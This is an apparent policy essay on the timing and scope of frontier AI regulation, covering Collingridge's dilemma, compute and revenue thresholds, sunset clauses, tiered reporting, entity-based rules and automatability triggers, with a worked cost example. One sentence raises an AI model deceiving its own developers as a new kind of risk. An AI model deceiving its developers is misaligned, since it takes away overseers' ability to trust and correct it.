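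Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the trouble with leaded gasoline. In the British Parliament that year, one member asked the government to refuse registration to cars that could exceed 20 miles an hour (Hansard, 1908). Another, Harold Cox, suggested a limit of 15 and complained that fast cars stirred up dust and ruined the roads. Better road surfaces later did much to fix both problems.

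Technologies become difficult to control over time because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that this flexibility costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy also thinks that most technologies fall between the two extremes. The effects of electric cars were far easier to forecast in 1990 than the effects of cars were in 1908.

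Regulators have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, finds that they have often caught up when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organizations can build in several layers of protection. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm and with technologies whose uses are broad and hard to define.

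Frontier AI has features of both groups. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and model theft is a familiar kind of security problem, but a model that deceives its own developers is a much newer problem. The answer to the dilemma may therefore differ by duty. Lawmakers probably know enough to require good security now, but not enough to set a precise limit on deceptive behavior.

### The case for starting early

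Supporters of early duties can argue that whatever a law leaves out becomes harder to regulate. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers learning which rules they need and an industry gaining the political power to block those rules. Policymakers learn mostly by watching people use AI, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But the industry also gains jobs, money and public sympathy as it grows. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. In this account, an exemption can become entrenched even if no firm has invested in reliance on it.

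Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, perhaps a new one, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it, though the industry might then capture the agency. Callander does not conclude that lawmakers should impose detailed rules now, since they don't yet know the right ones. A mild duty also wouldn't stop the industry from growing. Callander's argument supports deciding early who regulates AI more strongly than it supports deciding early what companies must do.

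The right timing also depends on how much policymakers can learn before people use a technology. Callander cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who favor holding an industry back if laboratory research can reveal the harms first. He also cites Gans, who shows that faster adoption can be better when people learn only from use. AI developers can test in advance whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not how a hundred million people will come to rely on it.

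Another argument for acting early is that companies build compliance tools for the developers a law covers first. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argue that when a law announces a future duty, software companies can expect a market for tools to meet it. By the same logic, they have little reason to build tools for developers the law leaves out. The best reply is that missing tools have rarely been the main obstacle to ending an exemption. The argument about tools also supports announcing a wide scope early more than it supports starting the duties early. European pension funds, for example, had years to prepare for a known deadline.

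The last argument is that AI develops faster than legislatures work. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. The same month OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it spent more computing power on each question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that basically every other frontier company had copied o1's approach by summer 2025. California's replacement law took effect in January 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of frontier regulation, for now, is to help the public understand technical changes like this one before clearly dangerous abilities appear.

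But if AI changes this fast, rules written early are also more likely to be wrong. Regulators have coped with being late before. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, but adds that catching up works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. Accepting some delay is therefore reasonable for people who expect AI's worst harms to arrive gradually, but not for those who expect a single catastrophe.

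### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting argue that early definitions go out of date. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the White House's science office that regulators should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while they gather evidence. Waiting has an "option value" because regulators can still write a better rule later. ICLE cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, on telecommunications rules from the 1980s and 1990s that delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

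Compute thresholds are already becoming outdated. When lawmakers first proposed them, about 99 percent of the computing for a model went into its initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 training after that stage took perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and they expected that share to rise. A smaller version of o1 outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly used too little computing to be covered by SB 1047.

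ICLE's own example suggests that reporting duties can come early even if safety rules come later. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules to protect passengers on commercial spaceflights, unless there was a serious incident. Companies still needed a license for each launch, and they had to disclose their safety records and warn passengers in writing. ICLE credits this policy with helping a thriving industry develop and giving regulators data for better rules. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

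Duties can become entrenched too. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, a magazine article from the 1990s, argues that once a regulation exists, the agency that runs it and the groups that benefit from it have strong reasons to keep it. The record on compliance duties is more mixed. Legislators have cut audits and record-keeping for companies that had already paid for them, and the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties before they began. A failure to pass a law also tends to last. In Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums, many measures that narrowly failed were still not law a century later.

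The third worry is that compliance costs protect large companies from small competitors. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* gives the example of a $2 million compliance bill, which would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20 percent for a startup with $10 million. It reports that concentration among suppliers of web technology rose by 17 percent in the week after the GDPR took effect, because websites dropped smaller suppliers. It also attributes a 30 percent fall in the number of community banks between 2012 and 2019 to the Dodd-Frank Act, but that evidence is weaker because the number of American banks had already been falling for decades.

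Frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom a $2 million cost would be at most 0.4 percent of revenue. But that threshold is itself a carve-out, and the more it protects small developers from early duties, the more lawmakers have to worry about whether they can cover those developers later.

### A worked example

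Suppose, using invented numbers, that a duty costs developers 1 unit to adopt now and 5 to retrofit later. If lawmakers act now, the duty has a chance p of proving badly designed, and fixing it costs 3. If they wait, it has a chance q of proving necessary, in which case the delay causes harm h.

Acting early costs 1 + 3p on average, and waiting costs 5q + h. Acting early is therefore cheaper when

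1 + 3p < 5q + h.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0.6, h = 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Acting early |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.4, h = 0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | Waiting |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.4, h = 2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | Acting early |
| p = 0.9, q = 0.4, h = 0, but fixing the duty costs 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Acting early |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.6, h = 0, but retrofitting costs 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Waiting |

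The first two rows differ only in how likely each kind of mistake is. In the second row, waiting is better until the harm in the meantime, h, exceeds 1.7. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about timing if their estimates of h differ, and h is the hardest of the numbers to estimate for AI.

The formula assumes that lawmakers can correct either mistake, which Callander doubts. If, in the second row, a necessary duty has only a 50 percent chance of passing later and the harm costs 20 if it doesn't pass, waiting costs 0.4 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20) = 5, so acting early is cheaper. But a bad duty may be just as hard to change. If there is only a 50 percent chance of fixing it, and leaving it in place costs 10, acting early costs 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10) = 6.85, and waiting is cheaper again. Entrenchment therefore doesn't favor acting early or waiting in general, and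 the better choice depends on which mistake would be harder to undo.

Lawmakers can also change the numbers, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. Acting early is safer when a duty is easy to correct, as Collingridge advised it should be, and waiting is safer when tools make it easier to catch up. Most proposals for avoiding the choice between acting early and waiting try to bring about one of these conditions.

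### Exemptions that expire by default

Supporters of an exemption with a sunset clause have to win a vote to keep it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, but that this difference is important because passing a law takes so much effort. Gersen favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks, when the first decision is likely to be wrong and the public may be overreacting. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they know legislators will return to the question and can punish anyone who misled them.

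ICLE wants sunset clauses in AI regulations, so that duties would lapse by default. A sunset clause on an exemption would instead extend duties to more developers by default. For example, if California's $500 million revenue threshold expired in 2030 and legislators did not renew it, every developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a risk framework.

There is limited historical support for putting expiry dates on exemptions. California's exemptions for employee data did expire, but only after voters had made it difficult for legislators to extend them. Congress has repeatedly renewed temporary tax breaks. From 1976, about half the American states passed laws to close government agencies unless a regular review justified keeping them. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, early reviews probably cleared out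 the least useful agencies, but the rest learned how to survive and the reviews became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed or weakened their laws. An expiry date for an AI exemption would have little effect if legislators were unwilling to let it lapse.

Kysar (2011) raises the main objection to temporary laws, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that lawmakers probably can't tell how long one should last. Kysar adds that these laws let lawmakers extract more from interest groups and make it harder for everyone to plan. Gersen concedes that legislators may examine a measure less carefully because it is temporary. Adler and Walker (2020) want Congress to return to reauthorizing regulatory statutes regularly, which would reopen a law's duties along with its exemptions.

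Some people also hope that a sunset would persuade opponents to accept a rule they would otherwise reject. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults, who read about proposed laws on drug overdoses or Medicaid. The laws had no sunset, a sunset on a fixed date, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but didn't make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants weren't legislators and the laws had nothing to do with AI, but the result gives reason to doubt that a sunset would win over opponents of early duties.

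### Thresholds that an agency can update

A legislature can set a first threshold and let an agency change it, which makes a badly chosen number easier to fix. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold this way. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the bill's compute threshold from January 2027. The agency could not have changed the bill's second threshold, a training cost of more than $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation.

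The fixed cost test would have weakened the agency's power. O'Keefe and Frazier note that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million when the threshold was first proposed in 2023. If the price of computing halved, training a model of that size would cost about $50 million, and the law would no longer cover it, however far the agency lowered the computing threshold.

Financial regulators have had the power to change the scope of their rules, and they have mostly used it to preserve or widen exemptions. The CFTC made its transitional threshold for swap dealers permanent, and the SEC created the exemption for small companies' audits by moving deadlines. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but regulated firms watch it more closely than the public does. If an agency could expand the scope of its rules but not narrow it, it could not use this power to widen exemptions. However, it also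 could not reverse a mistaken expansion without a new law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that even an expert agency would be updating a poor measure, because the computing used in training is less and less reliable as an indicator of what a model can do. Training computing is also hard to count. An agency would have to decide whether to include the computing that generated a model's training data, or a training run that failed and started again, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a much larger one. States might answer these questions differently, and developers could adjust their training to stay just below the threshold.

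### Light reporting for many, heavy duties for a few

Lawmakers could instead require a short report from every developer above a low threshold, and risk assessments and audits only from the largest. The reports would show how many companies were approaching the higher threshold and how quickly, giving lawmakers a better estimate of q in the worked example before they decided whether to impose the full duty. Developers would also have staff who knew the rules, which should make it cheaper to extend heavier duties to them. California already does some of this by requiring all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

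Precedents for light duties include spaceflight companies' disclosures and the reports that firms still have to make on currency contracts, which the US Treasury exempted from clearing houses in 2012. However, light duties can be unpopular too. For example, EU legislators agreed to free more companies from keeping full records of the personal data they use. Better information also doesn't guarantee action. The EPA found hazards in most of the wastes it studied but left most of them exempt.

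The cost to small firms is manageable if the report is short. A $20,000 report would cost a company with $10 million in revenue 0.2 percent of that revenue, the same share as R Street's $2 million figure for a company with $1 billion. The stronger objection is that regulators have little time and expertise, and thousands of reports from harmless companies could distract them from the few that matter.

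Lawmakers also have to choose carefully what moves a company into the higher tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the trigger is a dangerous ability the company finds in its own model, the company has a reason not to look for one.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's solution, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is to apply a law to companies based on their size and activity, whatever the features of their models. For example, a law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. The amount is illustrative, and they also suggest counting only spending on computing.

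They argue that many risks come from how a company works. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or use a powerful model internally where no outsider sees it. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together. A rule about companies also doesn't need to define when an updated model becomes a new one. The law could require the company to report regularly on any major new abilities it has found. A spending trigger would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no product, which the state laws' revenue test misses.

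American regulators already treat banks and insurers partly in this way. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug changes little after it goes on sale, so the law regulates each drug.

Banking also shows that company-level thresholds are no safer from lobbying than other thresholds. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. AIG shows the risk of defining the company too narrowly, since much of its trouble in 2008 came from a derivatives unit outside the insurance subsidiaries that state regulators supervised.

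Developers might try to evade the rules by dividing their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Dangerous abilities may also spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that rules for the largest companies would then still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

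### Starting duties when AI can do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, but they agree on a way to time the rules. They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as testing other models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. Lawmakers could therefore pass a duty now and have it begin only when AI can do most of the work cheaply. They call this an automatability trigger.

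Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Determining whether a model is covered currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company might not be able to afford. Under their sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every covered company for no more than $10,000 per model, and it could wrongly flag or clear no more than 1 percent of models. The figures are placeholders.

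Compliance sometimes becomes cheaper than expected. The cost of meeting the Obama administration's limits on power plants' carbon emissions turned out to be well below early estimates, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But automation can't remove every compliance burden. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI agents can't physically guard a data center, and that a required six-month wait before a release would still take six months.

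The history of temporary exemptions counts against the idea. The UK exempted pension funds from clearing until a solution could be found, but the funds had no reason to find one, and the exemption became permanent. Exempt developers would have as little reason to help build the test that would end their exemption. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that the trigger would create a market for compliance tools, so outside vendors would do the work. But a vendor would have to spend money on a product before knowing whether the Secretary would approve it.

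Proving that a test was accurate enough could also take years. To be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, evaluators would have to run it on around 300 dangerous models without a miss. They are unlikely to have that many, and building them would create the risk that the law was meant to prevent.

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that duties might start too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools do. Lawmakers could limit this risk by adding a final date. For example, a duty could begin when a test qualified or on January 1, 2029, whichever came first. The European Commission proposed a similar combination for the EU's high-risk duties, but legislators kept only the dates. With both, a duty could start before the final date if the tools were ready, and the date would give vendors a reason to build them even if exempt developers refused to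 help.
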